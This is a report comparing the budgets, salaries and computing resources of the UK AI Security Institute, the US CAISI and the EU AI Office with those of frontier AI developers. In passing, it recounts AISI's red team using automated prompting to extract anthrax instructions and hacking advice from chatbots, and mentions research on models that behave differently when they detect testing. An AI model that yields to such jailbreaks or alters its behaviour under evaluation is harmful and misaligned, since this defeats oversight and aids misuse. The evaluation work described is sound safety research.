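# Pay, budgets and computing power of government AI institutes compared with frontier AI developers

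## The government institutes and why their resources matter

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European AI Office are public bodies that examine the most capable AI models. A few companies, known as frontier developers, build these models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments set up the three bodies between November 2023 and January 2024, when officials had few ways to assess such models themselves. AISI and CAISI test models with the developers' consent. The AI Office enforces the EU AI Act and, since August 2026, can require developers to allow testing.

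Frontier AI developers have far more money than the government institutes, pay their staff far more and run far more of the specialised chips that AI models need. This gap raises the question of whether a public body on civil-service pay can still test a frontier model and reach its own conclusions.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that they told him the pace of progress had surprised even the people responsible for it. He announced the institute that November at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

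The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the minister in charge, changed "Safety" to "Security" and explained why in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. Kyle (2025) wanted the institute to concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and to leave bias and freedom of speech to others. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle kept one older concern, that harm might come from the models themselves and not only from people misusing them. He also told the institute to test models from any source, whether or not the public can download them.

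Until July 2026 AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham abolished that department within days of becoming prime minister, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government, under *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister but separated it from other AI work. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) notes that the business ministry took over AI adoption, the culture ministry took the government's AI incubator, and it was unclear how much of this the AI minister would oversee day to day.

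AISI's technical staff mostly do evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The New York Times watched four of them at work in May 2026. They asked a chatbot for help making anthrax, and it refused. They then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced instructions. The same red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, had recently got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The team reports such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

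Other staff measure models' capabilities. One test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours; models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster. Others study whether models notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and whether chatbots can shift people's political opinions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also funds outside research, briefs ministers and allied governments, and gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI would also work out with the National Cyber Security Centre how the country should respond to an incident involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

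No law obliges a company to take part in any of this. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes AISI as dependent on developers' goodwill. That goodwill turned out to depend in part on the US government in September 2026, when the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. 17 days passed before access resumed. Even when AISI has access, its researchers receive no information about how developers train their leading models, The New York Times reported.

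### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American body also dates from November 2023. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. It relied on voluntary agreements for access to models. Under President Biden, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports.

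The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change reflects the federal government's switch from the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", not a discovery about the technology. Some experts quoted in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) find the new term more aspirational than accurate. This report uses "CAISI" for the organisation under all three names.

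CAISI's staff, like AISI's, assess the safety of new models, but outsiders can see less of CAISI's work. The center used to publish reports on how particular systems performed, but it had stopped by August 2026, and members of Congress were asking why.

CAISI's place in government has also become uncertain. It is formally still a division of the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the center and that three of its senior people would move to the White House. ABC News found in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others expect closeness to the president to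 bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The disagreement is about independence from politicians, which is separate from independence from developers. A well-funded center could test models without the companies' help and still be barred from publishing the results.

### The European AI Office

The AI Office is a regulator, and model testing is only part of its job. The European Commission, the EU's executive, established it by a decision of 24 January 2024 to carry out the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* describes the office as a function of the Commission and says that the Act's references to the office mean the Commission. The office is therefore not a separate agency. Its staff work in DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, and the Commission holds its legal powers.

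The European Commission's European AI Office has more than 125 staff in six units. Several units promote AI in robotics, in health care or for public benefit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office spends much of its time writing guidelines, codes of practice that it negotiates with developers and scientists, benchmarks for measuring models, and questions to companies about their compliance.

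Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, a category that includes every frontier model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the stages of the procedure. Article 91 lets the office demand information, and companies risk a fine if they don't respond or give misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, or if the office's panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a serious risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives.

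The developer then has to give the evaluators access to the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* covers access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send queries to another, and through other technical means, including source code. A draft of the detailed rules also listed the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

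The office first used these powers within weeks, on 24 August, when it sent model providers formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models the Act classes as a systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes a shift from very cooperative supervision to an expectation that companies have their documents ready. A request for documents is a much weaker check than a model evaluation, though, and takes a small unit much less effort.

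### Borrowed expertise

A government that cannot evaluate a model itself has to rely on people who can, and most of them work for the developers. It may end up accepting the developer's choice of tests, interpretation of the results and assurance that a fault is fixed, without being able to tell whether that assurance is sound. This weakens officials' control over the company even where the law is strong, because they cannot penalise a breach they cannot recognise. Sunak told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The remedy is independent evaluation capacity, meaning enough staff, money, computing power and access to the model for a public body to run its own tests and draw its own conclusions.

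A legislature funds a public body in two steps, which press reports often confuse. It first passes an authorisation, a law that permits it to grant a sum later. It then passes an appropriation, which grants the money for a stated period. If a bill authorises $50 million for an institute, the institute cannot spend any of it until an appropriation follows.

Comparing salaries alone can mislead because total compensation also includes bonuses, pension, other benefits and, at an AI company, shares. To avoid a conflict of interest, Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs AISI, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining, giving up gains that a table of salaries would not show. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times wrote that its value might soon reach $900 billion.

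Computing power, or compute, is needed both to make a model and to use it. A training run is the computation that produces the model, and at the frontier it occupies an enormous number of chips for weeks or months. Inference is the computation needed each time somebody runs the model. An outside evaluator mostly needs inference. Developers sometimes supply it through model credits, which give free or discounted use of their models in place of money. Credits help a public budget go further, but they also make the tester dependent on a favour from the company it is testing.

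### What a large gap does and does not prove

The institutes and the developers differ in budget, pay and computing power. The budget gap is the difference in what each can spend in a year. The pay gap is the difference between what a researcher earns in government and what the same researcher could earn at a developer. The compute gap is the difference in the chips, or hours of chip time, that each can use. These gaps have different causes and need different remedies. For example, a larger appropriation does not raise pay if civil-service rules cap salaries, and raising the cap does not provide more chips.

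Even a thousandfold gap in spending between a developer and an institute would be weak evidence of whether the institute can do its work, because most of the developer's money goes on training models, serving customers and selling, which a tester does not do. Regulators of other products are in the same position. The US road-safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies inside and publishes the results, and it does not need a car factory to do this. AISI's red team took six hours to break ChatGPT safeguards built by a company with vastly more staff and chips.

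That result has limits as evidence. A tester needs only one success to show that a safeguard fails. Showing that a model cannot help a novice build a weapon, or will not deceive its operators, requires a wide search that finds nothing, and how much that search proves depends on the tester's skill and compute. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times. This is good evidence that a small public team can find faults, but much weaker evidence that it could reliably judge a model safe after finding none. Crash tests also follow a settled method on a product that changes slowly, whereas AI evaluators have to keep inventing tests for models that may be out of date within months.

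The size of a gap matters most where an institute and a developer compete for the same thing. They compete for staff but not for budgets, since a company's revenue takes nothing from a ministry. AISI pays at most about £145,000 a year to staff below its senior leaders, which directly affects who applies and how long they stay, although many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars to work there. The compute gap matters less than the pay gap but more than the budget gap. An institute needs only a small fraction of the compute that a training run uses, but it needs more as models take on longer tasks, because testing an agent that works for a day uses far more inference than testing a model with a single question.

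An institute's access to models does not follow from its resources. AISI, the best funded of these bodies, lost early access to new models for 17 days even though its budget had not been cut. The AI Office has a right to demand access but only a few dozen people to use it. If an institute lacks the capacity to do its work, there should be more direct evidence of it than the ratio of its resources to a developer's, such as tests that nobody ran, posts that stayed empty, or official conclusions that rest on the developer's own figures.

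## What budget documents show

Governments publish separate budgets for two of the institutes, AISI and CAISI, and AISI's is by far the larger. In its research and development plans to 2030, DSIT (2025) gave AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million. CAISI has about $10 million a year. Its parent body, NIST, wants to raise this to $28.0 million, according to NIST officials Gates and Szakal in *NIST Budget Update* (June 2026). The AI Office has no budget of its own.

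These sums differ in how firm they are. A British ministry's plan is its own estimate of what it will allot, and the ministry can change the plan. An American budget request is what the president asks Congress for, and Congress often appropriates a different amount. Actual spending, which British officials call the outturn, can differ from a plan, a request or an appropriation.

| Body | Period | Money or staff | Status | Source |
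|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025–26 | £66 million | Planned | DSIT |
| AISI | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year | Planned | DSIT |
| AISI | No period given | £120 million extra | Announced October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | $10 million | Allocated | ABC News |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | $11.0 million | NIST's baseline | Gates and Szakal |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2027 | $28.0 million | Requested | Gates and Szakal |
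| AI Office | 2026 | More than 125 staff, no separate budget | In post | European Commission |

The British financial year runs from April to March. The American one starts in October and is named after the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

### AISI's core budget

The £60 million a year comes from the June 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departmental budgets. DSIT received £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, including £240 million for AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That £240 million equals four years at £60 million, so DSIT's October 2025 table divided up money the government had already announced, and adding the two figures together would count the same money twice.

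The plan cuts AISI's budget by 9% in its first year and then holds it level. DSIT said in a footnote that the money was to "maintain current operations". Because the figure is in cash terms, inflation will reduce its value. At 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy about as much as £56.5 million in 2026–27. AISI's costs are likely to rise even if it runs no more tests than before, because longer tasks require more computing power.

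The same table shows growing budgets for other research bodies. The budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British science, grows by 13% between 2025–26 and 2029–30. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs risky projects, more than doubles over the same period. AISI's budget is the smallest of the nine listed, at 0.4% of the £55.4 billion total. In late 2025, then, the British government had made no provision for a larger AISI.

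It is harder to know how closely AISI's spending follows this plan. DSIT warned that the figures were a guide and would not necessarily match actual spending. It wanted to be free to move money between years, and from programmes that underspent or performed poorly to others that did well. The government abolished DSIT nine months later.

AISI's budget probably moved with it to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly reported that when the minister Ruth Anderson explained the move, she also confirmed that UKRI, which changed departments too, would keep its £9.22 billion. That is DSIT's figure for UKRI in 2026–27, so at least one part of DSIT's plan remained in place after DSIT ceased to exist. The Treasury also described the £120 million as "additional", which implies that AISI still had a core budget.

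### The extra £120 million

The new £120 million is for research, testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years the money has to last, so its effect on AISI's annual budget is unclear. It is probably a total for several years, because the same announcement specified "per year" when it promised £10 million for work on how AI will affect jobs. The Budget of 28 October confirmed the £120 million, but *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists the sum without a time period.

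| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | AISI's budget per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million |
| Four years | £30 million | £90 million |

Spreading the money over three years would fit the existing plan, which has three years left after 2026–27. Even over four years, it would raise AISI's annual budget by half. That is a real change of policy, as DSIT had planned for no growth a year earlier. The policy may change again, because HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) refers to another spending review in 2027, and such reviews normally replace departments' earlier plans.

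AISI gets about a sixth of the government's package of more than £700 million for AI, so headlines about the Budget make AISI look richer than it is. Much of the rest goes to other security projects. A new National Agentic Security Unit gets £40 million to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. Another £70 million funds a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million funds AI-assisted cyber defence. A biosecurity programme gets £165 million, and its laboratory can also use up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these projects funds AISI's evaluations, though they may make Britain safer and some may help AISI indirectly.

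### CAISI's appropriation and request

For fiscal 2026, Congress provided NIST with $55 million for AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for CAISI. The center could receive less than the full $10 million.

NIST's own baseline is slightly higher, at $11.0 million. Gates and Szakal do not explain the difference, which may come from other NIST funds or an adjustment for rising costs. Their timeline also lists NIST's fiscal 2026 spending plan as under executive branch review, so the figure may not have been final even in June, more than eight months into the fiscal year. A million dollars is significant for a body of this size, but it does not change the comparison with Britain or the developers.

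The request for fiscal 2027 would add $17.0 million to CAISI's baseline, raising its funding to about two and a half times the current level. The same request would shrink the rest of NIST, with funding for the laboratory programmes falling by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

Only part of the $28.0 million would pay for independent evaluation. NIST's first stated purpose for the money is to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and strengthen the country's dominance in the market. NIST also wants CAISI to lead American testing of commercial AI systems, including for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, to examine leading Chinese models and to assess how fast AI is progressing. A body that promotes an industry has a reason to judge its products leniently. The request does not divide the money between promotion and testing, so it is unclear how much of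 the increase would go to the people who test models.

NIST's total budget is a poor guide to how much its scientists have to spend. It rose by 60% in fiscal 2026, from $1,157.0 million to $1,847.1 million. According to March 2026 slides by Gates and Szakal, Congress directed $663.2 million to outside research and construction projects of its own choosing, up from nothing the year before. Funding for NIST's buildings rose by $40.2 million, while funding for its laboratory programmes fell by $13.3 million.

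By mid-June the House of Representatives had produced its own figures for fiscal 2027, with $725.4 million for the laboratory programmes, slightly less than the president requested. NIST's summary of the House figures has no separate line for CAISI, so it is unclear from the summary whether the center would get its increase. The Senate had yet to produce its version, and the two chambers would then have to agree on one.

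There was no sign of the extra money by November. Five weeks into fiscal 2027, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News still put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year. When Congress misses the October deadline, it usually keeps agencies running at the previous year's rate until it passes a full appropriation. Agencies generally cannot use this stopgap funding to expand, so a late decision hurts a growing agency more than a stable one. If CAISI got its $28.0 million halfway through the year, it would have only six months to hire people and sign contracts. Bills that would only authorise larger sums for the center, without appropriating them, would not solve this.

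By August, OpenAI, one of the companies that CAISI tests, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. This suggests that industry opposition is not what keeps the center small. It does not prove that a larger CAISI would be lenient. A company may want a competent federal tester because it prefers one set of tests to many, or because government approval reassures customers.

### Comparing the American and British budgets

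The Associated Press calculated that CAISI gets about one-eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, does. This is correct for AISI's core budget of £60 million, which is about $80 million, or eight times CAISI's $10 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* uses the same exchange rate, converting £120 million to $161 million.

The ratio leaves out the new British money, however, and could soon be too low or too high. If AISI spends the £120 million over three years, it will have about $134 million a year, more than 13 times CAISI's current allocation. If Congress also grants the full $28.0 million, AISI's budget will be just under five times CAISI's.

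The two budgets also pay for different things. AISI funds outside researchers as well as its own staff, so not all of its £60 million goes on testing. CAISI belongs to a large scientific institute that had about $45 million for other AI work in fiscal 2026, and it may be able to get help from colleagues whose salaries do not appear in its own allocation. The gap in testing capacity could therefore be smaller than eight to one, though this help seems unlikely to close it.

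Neither DSIT's plan nor NIST's slides include a headcount, but their budget figures limit how many people each body can employ. If a technical specialist at CAISI costs $250,000 a year, including pension, other benefits and office costs, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing power, contractors or travel. If a specialist at AISI costs £200,000 on the same basis, and half the budget goes on staff, £60 million pays for 150 people. The costs per person are assumptions, and lower costs would raise both numbers. On any plausible assumption, though, CAISI has to cover cyber-attacks, biology, chemistry and Chinese models with a few dozen people at most.

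### Why the AI Office has no budget line

The EU budget sets a yearly sum for each separate agency. The AI Office is part of a Commission department, so its money comes from several budgets that also pay for other things. The Commission's administrative budget covers its officials' salaries, and wider programmes, such as the one for digital technology, fund its projects. Any single figure for the office would depend on how much of each programme was counted, and it would include units that promote AI. Staff numbers are a better measure of what the EU devotes to supervising frontier models.

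The published staff numbers differ mostly because they count different groups. The highest total for the whole office is 140, while the Commission gives "more than 125". The two units that enforce the AI Act together have 71 people. About 40 people work on safety, which is consistent with the 36 Stan counted in the evaluation unit in July 2026. Small differences probably reflect the date of the count and whether it includes temporary staff and vacancies.

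If the evaluation unit is one of the two enforcement units, as its work suggests, about half of the office's staff enforce the Act and about a quarter can test a model. The other enforcement staff, around 35 people, would deal with legal questions and company documents. They cannot do the engineers' work, but they also matter for the office's independence, because an evaluation has no effect unless someone can turn its findings into a case that holds up in court.

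The Commission plans to add roughly 40 contract posts in 2027. If all of them went to enforcement, the two units would grow by more than half, to about 111 people. The posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, which the member states and the European Parliament have to agree on, so they are closer to CAISI's request than to an appropriation. Contract staff are employed for limited periods, which suits specialists who want a few years in government but means the office will have to replace them regularly.

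### What the developers earn and spend

Anthropic's accounts became public in 2026 because the company was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. It reported revenue of $17 billion for July to September in its filing of 2 November, which Fortune summarised in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million in those three months, so its operating costs were about $17.6 billion.

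An older figure gives a more cautious comparison. *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), a Reuters report in Dunya News, puts Anthropic's operating expenses at more than $12 billion in all of 2025. That is about 150 times AISI's planned annual budget and 1,200 times CAISI's. The growth between the two figures is very large, but its exact size is uncertain because "operating expenses" sometimes leaves out the direct cost of serving customers.

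Some larger numbers in the accounts are less useful for this purpose. Anthropic reported about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, but these are payable over a number of years and cannot be compared with an institute's annual budget. The company's net loss for the quarter, $23.3 billion, was mostly an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, so it is a poor measure of what Anthropic spent. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans up to $205 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), but Alphabet's data centres also run its search engine, its video site and other companies' software.

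Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to about $7.7 million an hour over the quarter's 92 days. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the equivalent of CAISI's $10 million budget in 1.3 hours and AISI's £60 million budget in a little over 10 hours. It would take in the $28.0 million that NIST has requested in 3.6 hours, and all of AISI's extra £120 million in about 21 hours.

The calculation is correct, but it is a poor measure of whether an institute can do its job. A year earlier, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion a quarter. At that rate, it would have needed 16 hours to earn CAISI's $10 million and more than five days to earn AISI's £60 million. By this measure, both institutes became 12 times weaker in a year, even if their staff, equipment and skills stayed the same. Revenue rises with the number of customers, but a model does not take more work to test because a million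 more people have subscribed to it.

A company also can't freely spend its revenue on its own testers. Anthropic's costs in the quarter were higher than its income, and much of the money went on computing power. Revenue still matters indirectly, because a fast-growing company can offer higher salaries and attract investors who value its shares more highly. Those effects are clearer in pay than in a budget comparison.

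It would be fairer to compare an institute's budget with what a developer spends on testing its own models for danger, since the institute tries to repeat or check that work. American accounting rules require a total for research and development, but companies don't have to separate safety research or evaluation from the work of making models more capable. The two would also be hard to separate, because engineers who test how well a model writes software may be looking for a danger, a selling point or both.

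Even a small share of a developer's costs could exceed the institutes' budgets. If Anthropic spent 1% of its third-quarter costs on evaluation, that would be about $176 million in three months, more than twice AISI's core budget for a year. If it spent 0.1%, the annual total would be about $70 million, slightly less than AISI's core budget. The real share could be higher or lower than these examples. AISI's budget could therefore be comparable to that of a developer's own testers or many times smaller, and we can't tell which from Anthropic's revenue.

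AISI and CAISI also have to spread their money across the models of all the leading developers, and CAISI is meant to study Chinese models too. A developer's testers concentrate on its own models, which they can examine throughout training. An institute that spent as much as a developer would therefore still have less for each model. However, it can use the same test on many models, and it does not have to test everything that a company tests. An institute that looked only for the gravest dangers could do so on a fraction of a developer's evaluation budget if it could hire people who know how to find them.

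## What pay scales, job advertisements and company accounts show

The institutes pay AI specialists well by public service standards, but far less than developers do. AISI offers its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. OpenAI's British company spent an average of about £2.3 million on each employee in 2025, mostly in shares. A few very large packages can raise that average, so an ordinary engineer at OpenAI probably earns less, but still several times as much as one at AISI.

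Government AI institutes publish pay scales and job advertisements, which show what they are willing to offer a recruit. Company accounts show total spending on staff, but seldom how it was divided among employees. Any comparison needs assumptions about how much of that total a particular engineer would receive, so the results are approximate.

### AISI's salary bands

A British ministry gives each post a grade with its own salary range. The ranges rise from administrative assistant to Grade 6, just below the senior civil service. On the ordinary scale, an experienced engineer at AISI would earn about £62,000.

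AISI pays a technical allowance on top of this base salary. The current figures come from *Misuse Red Team*, an AISI advertisement for people to attack models' safeguards, which closed on 30 September 2026. The last column below applies AISI's pension rate of 28.97% to the base salary.

| Level | Salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,500 |
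| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

The allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of the salary. Staff receive it with their base salary and can spend it as they like, according to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The same pay bands appear in *Research Engineer*, an AISI advertisement for a team that studies AI's effects on society, so they are not limited to people who break safeguards. AISI also keeps these jobs outside the pay framework for the government's other digital specialists because, it says, they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

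The four base salaries probably correspond to the four civil-service grades from higher executive officer to Grade 6. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base, which suggests that AISI has no higher grade to offer below the senior civil service and can pay its best specialists more only through the allowance.

The pension is less generous than it looks because AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary and nothing on the allowance. At Level 7, it contributes £21,600 a year, which is 15% of total pay of £145,000. If the same rate applied to total pay, AISI would contribute about £42,000.

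Civil-service pay rises have also reduced the allowance instead of raising total salaries. An older AISI advertisement, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, listed a Level 3 base of £35,720, about £4,100 less than now. Another early AISI advertisement listed a Level 4 base of £42,495, about £4,900 less than now. Both offered the same total salaries as in 2026, so the salary on offer has fallen after inflation. Base pay has risen by more than 11%, but the allowance has fallen by the same number of pounds, and a new recruit gains only £1,200 to £1,400 a year in pension contributions.

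Actual pay can also differ from the advertised band. AISI says most offers fall within its range, so some fall outside it. Staff seconded from other employers may have different benefits, and the senior civil service has its own pay scale.

### Federal pay at CAISI

Most American civil servants in professional jobs are on the General Schedule, a national pay scale of 15 grades with ten steps in each. The grade depends on how difficult the job is, and employees move up the steps with time. The government adds a percentage based on local wages, about a third in Washington. The cap on the total is just under $200,000, which is the salary at Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the scale for senior political appointees. In Washington, employees on the top steps of the highest grade all reach this cap and earn the same.

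NIST, CAISI's parent body, has run its own pay system since the late 1980s. It merges the General Schedule's grades into a few broad bands, so managers can start strong recruits on higher salaries and give larger rises for good work. Scientists can reach a given salary sooner than on the General Schedule, but the pay ceiling for ordinary posts is the same.

American law allows some exceptions. An agency can offer a bonus to recruit or keep someone, normally up to a quarter of basic pay for each year of service. It can also ask permission to designate a position as critical, with a salary of up to about $250,000. Or it can borrow a researcher from a university or non-profit, which may keep paying part or all of the salary. Each route requires paperwork and approvals, and none includes anything like the share awards that AI developers offer.

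Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told a House committee in 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily make more money in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he wanted the center to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". A short tour reduces the pay a recruit gives up. Someone who forgoes $500,000 a year loses $1 million over two years, compared with $10 million over twenty. But the center would have to replace its specialists every few years, which some proposals for special federal pay aim to avoid.

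### Contract agents at the AI Office

Besides permanent officials, the European Commission hires temporary agents and contract agents. Temporary agents fill vacant posts for a set time or do highly specialised work. Contract agents add staff where the Commission has too few officials. The AI Office plans to use contract agents for the roughly 40 enforcement posts it hopes to fill in 2027.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) puts paralegals in function group III and technology specialists in function group IV, the highest group for contract staff. Group IV also includes lawyers and operations specialists, some of whom would arrange meetings and manage correspondence. An expert in breaking models' safeguards therefore starts on the same pay scale as an administrator, although developers compete to hire only the safeguards expert.

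Within a group, the European Commission sets each recruit's grade and step according to previous professional experience. Its *MAKE A DIFFERENCE* (2026), a notice for an administrative job in group III, cites a 2017 decision that sets the criteria. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that the criteria leave a manager little room to offer more to someone with rare skills. AISI, by contrast, can pay above normal civil-service rates.

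The AI Office's advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, according to Transformer. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said these were good salaries in any member state and almost any other sector, but not competitive for people with AI expertise. The figures understate what staff take home. EU employees pay EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and those who move to Brussels from abroad usually get an expatriation allowance of 16% of basic pay. Some also receive family allowances.

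The AI Office's first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to a maximum of six years. A specialist therefore has to weigh the salary against the risk of having to leave. Developers usually spread a share award over about four years, so someone who leaves partway through to join the AI Office may give up the remaining shares for a one-year contract. The AI Office also has a smaller pool of candidates, because applicants must be EU citizens, whereas AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality.

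### What developers' accounts show

The clearest British figures come from OpenAI UK, which employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each, according to Ingham (2026) in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a summary of an article in The Guardian, lists £87 million of this as salaries and £168 million as shares, or about £790,000 and £1.5 million per person. The average total roughly doubled from £1.1 million a year earlier.

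A few people could account for much of this average. If five of the 110 received £20 million each, the average for the other 105 would be £1.5 million, about a third lower than the published figure. The accounts do not show whether anyone received that much. The average also covers lawyers, managers and sales staff, so it understates engineers' pay if engineers earn more than those colleagues.

The accounts of Google DeepMind, the other large developer in London, don't give enough information to calculate an average staff cost per employee. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 states that other Alphabet companies directly employ its workforce and charge it for the staff. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts the charge at £1.01 billion in 2024 and notes that the accounts have not disclosed an average number of employees in recent years. The charge would average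 £505,000 per person if it covered 2,000 people, or £337,000 if it covered 3,000. Any average for DeepMind therefore depends on a headcount from another source, which may not count the same people as the charge covers.

The charge also reflects how Alphabet divides costs between its companies. DeepMind's administrative expenses fell by £277 million in 2024, which the directors attributed to lower charges from the rest of the group, so the fall does not show that DeepMind's researchers were paid less.

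American figures are available for Anthropic because it sold shares on the stock market in November 2026. Its staff cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of that year, or $106,920 per employee per month, as Kabir (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. That would be about $1.28 million per employee per year. The calculation matches the company's headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September. If Anthropic was still growing during the quarter, its average headcount was lower and the true cost per person was somewhat higher.

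A single very large pay package can distort an average even across thousands of people. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. If Anthropic paid one person $1 billion in a single year, its average cost per employee would rise by almost $190,000, nearly as much as AISI's highest advertised salary, even if everyone else's pay stayed the same.

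Staff accounted for about a tenth of Anthropic's operating costs in that quarter, so doubling everyone's pay would raise its costs by about 10%. An institute that spends half its budget on staff would need a 50% larger budget to do the same. Developers can therefore raise pay much more easily than the institutes can when specialists are scarce.

### Share awards before and after a flotation

Anthropic's outstanding employee share awards were worth about $232.5 billion at the flotation price of $83 a share, or $43.9 million per employee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). This is the largest figure for pay at a developer, but it is not annual pay, because it covers every award still outstanding and the company could have granted some of them years earlier.

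The awards consist of 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, which averaged $2.91. Subtracting this price lowers the average from $43.9 million to $42.9 million. A restricted stock unit turns into a share once the employee has met its conditions, such as staying for a set time. None of the units in the total had met their service condition on 19 November, so employees who left too soon would lose them. The units account for about $16 million of the $43.9 million.

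The total also doesn't show how the awards are divided among employees, as EconoTimes points out. If 5% of employees held 80% of the value, the average for everyone else would be $9.2 million, about a fifth of the published average.

The value of an award also depends on the date of the valuation. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and at about $1.5 trillion at the flotation six months later, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. At that price the average award was worth about $51 million, more than $7 million above its value at the IPO price.

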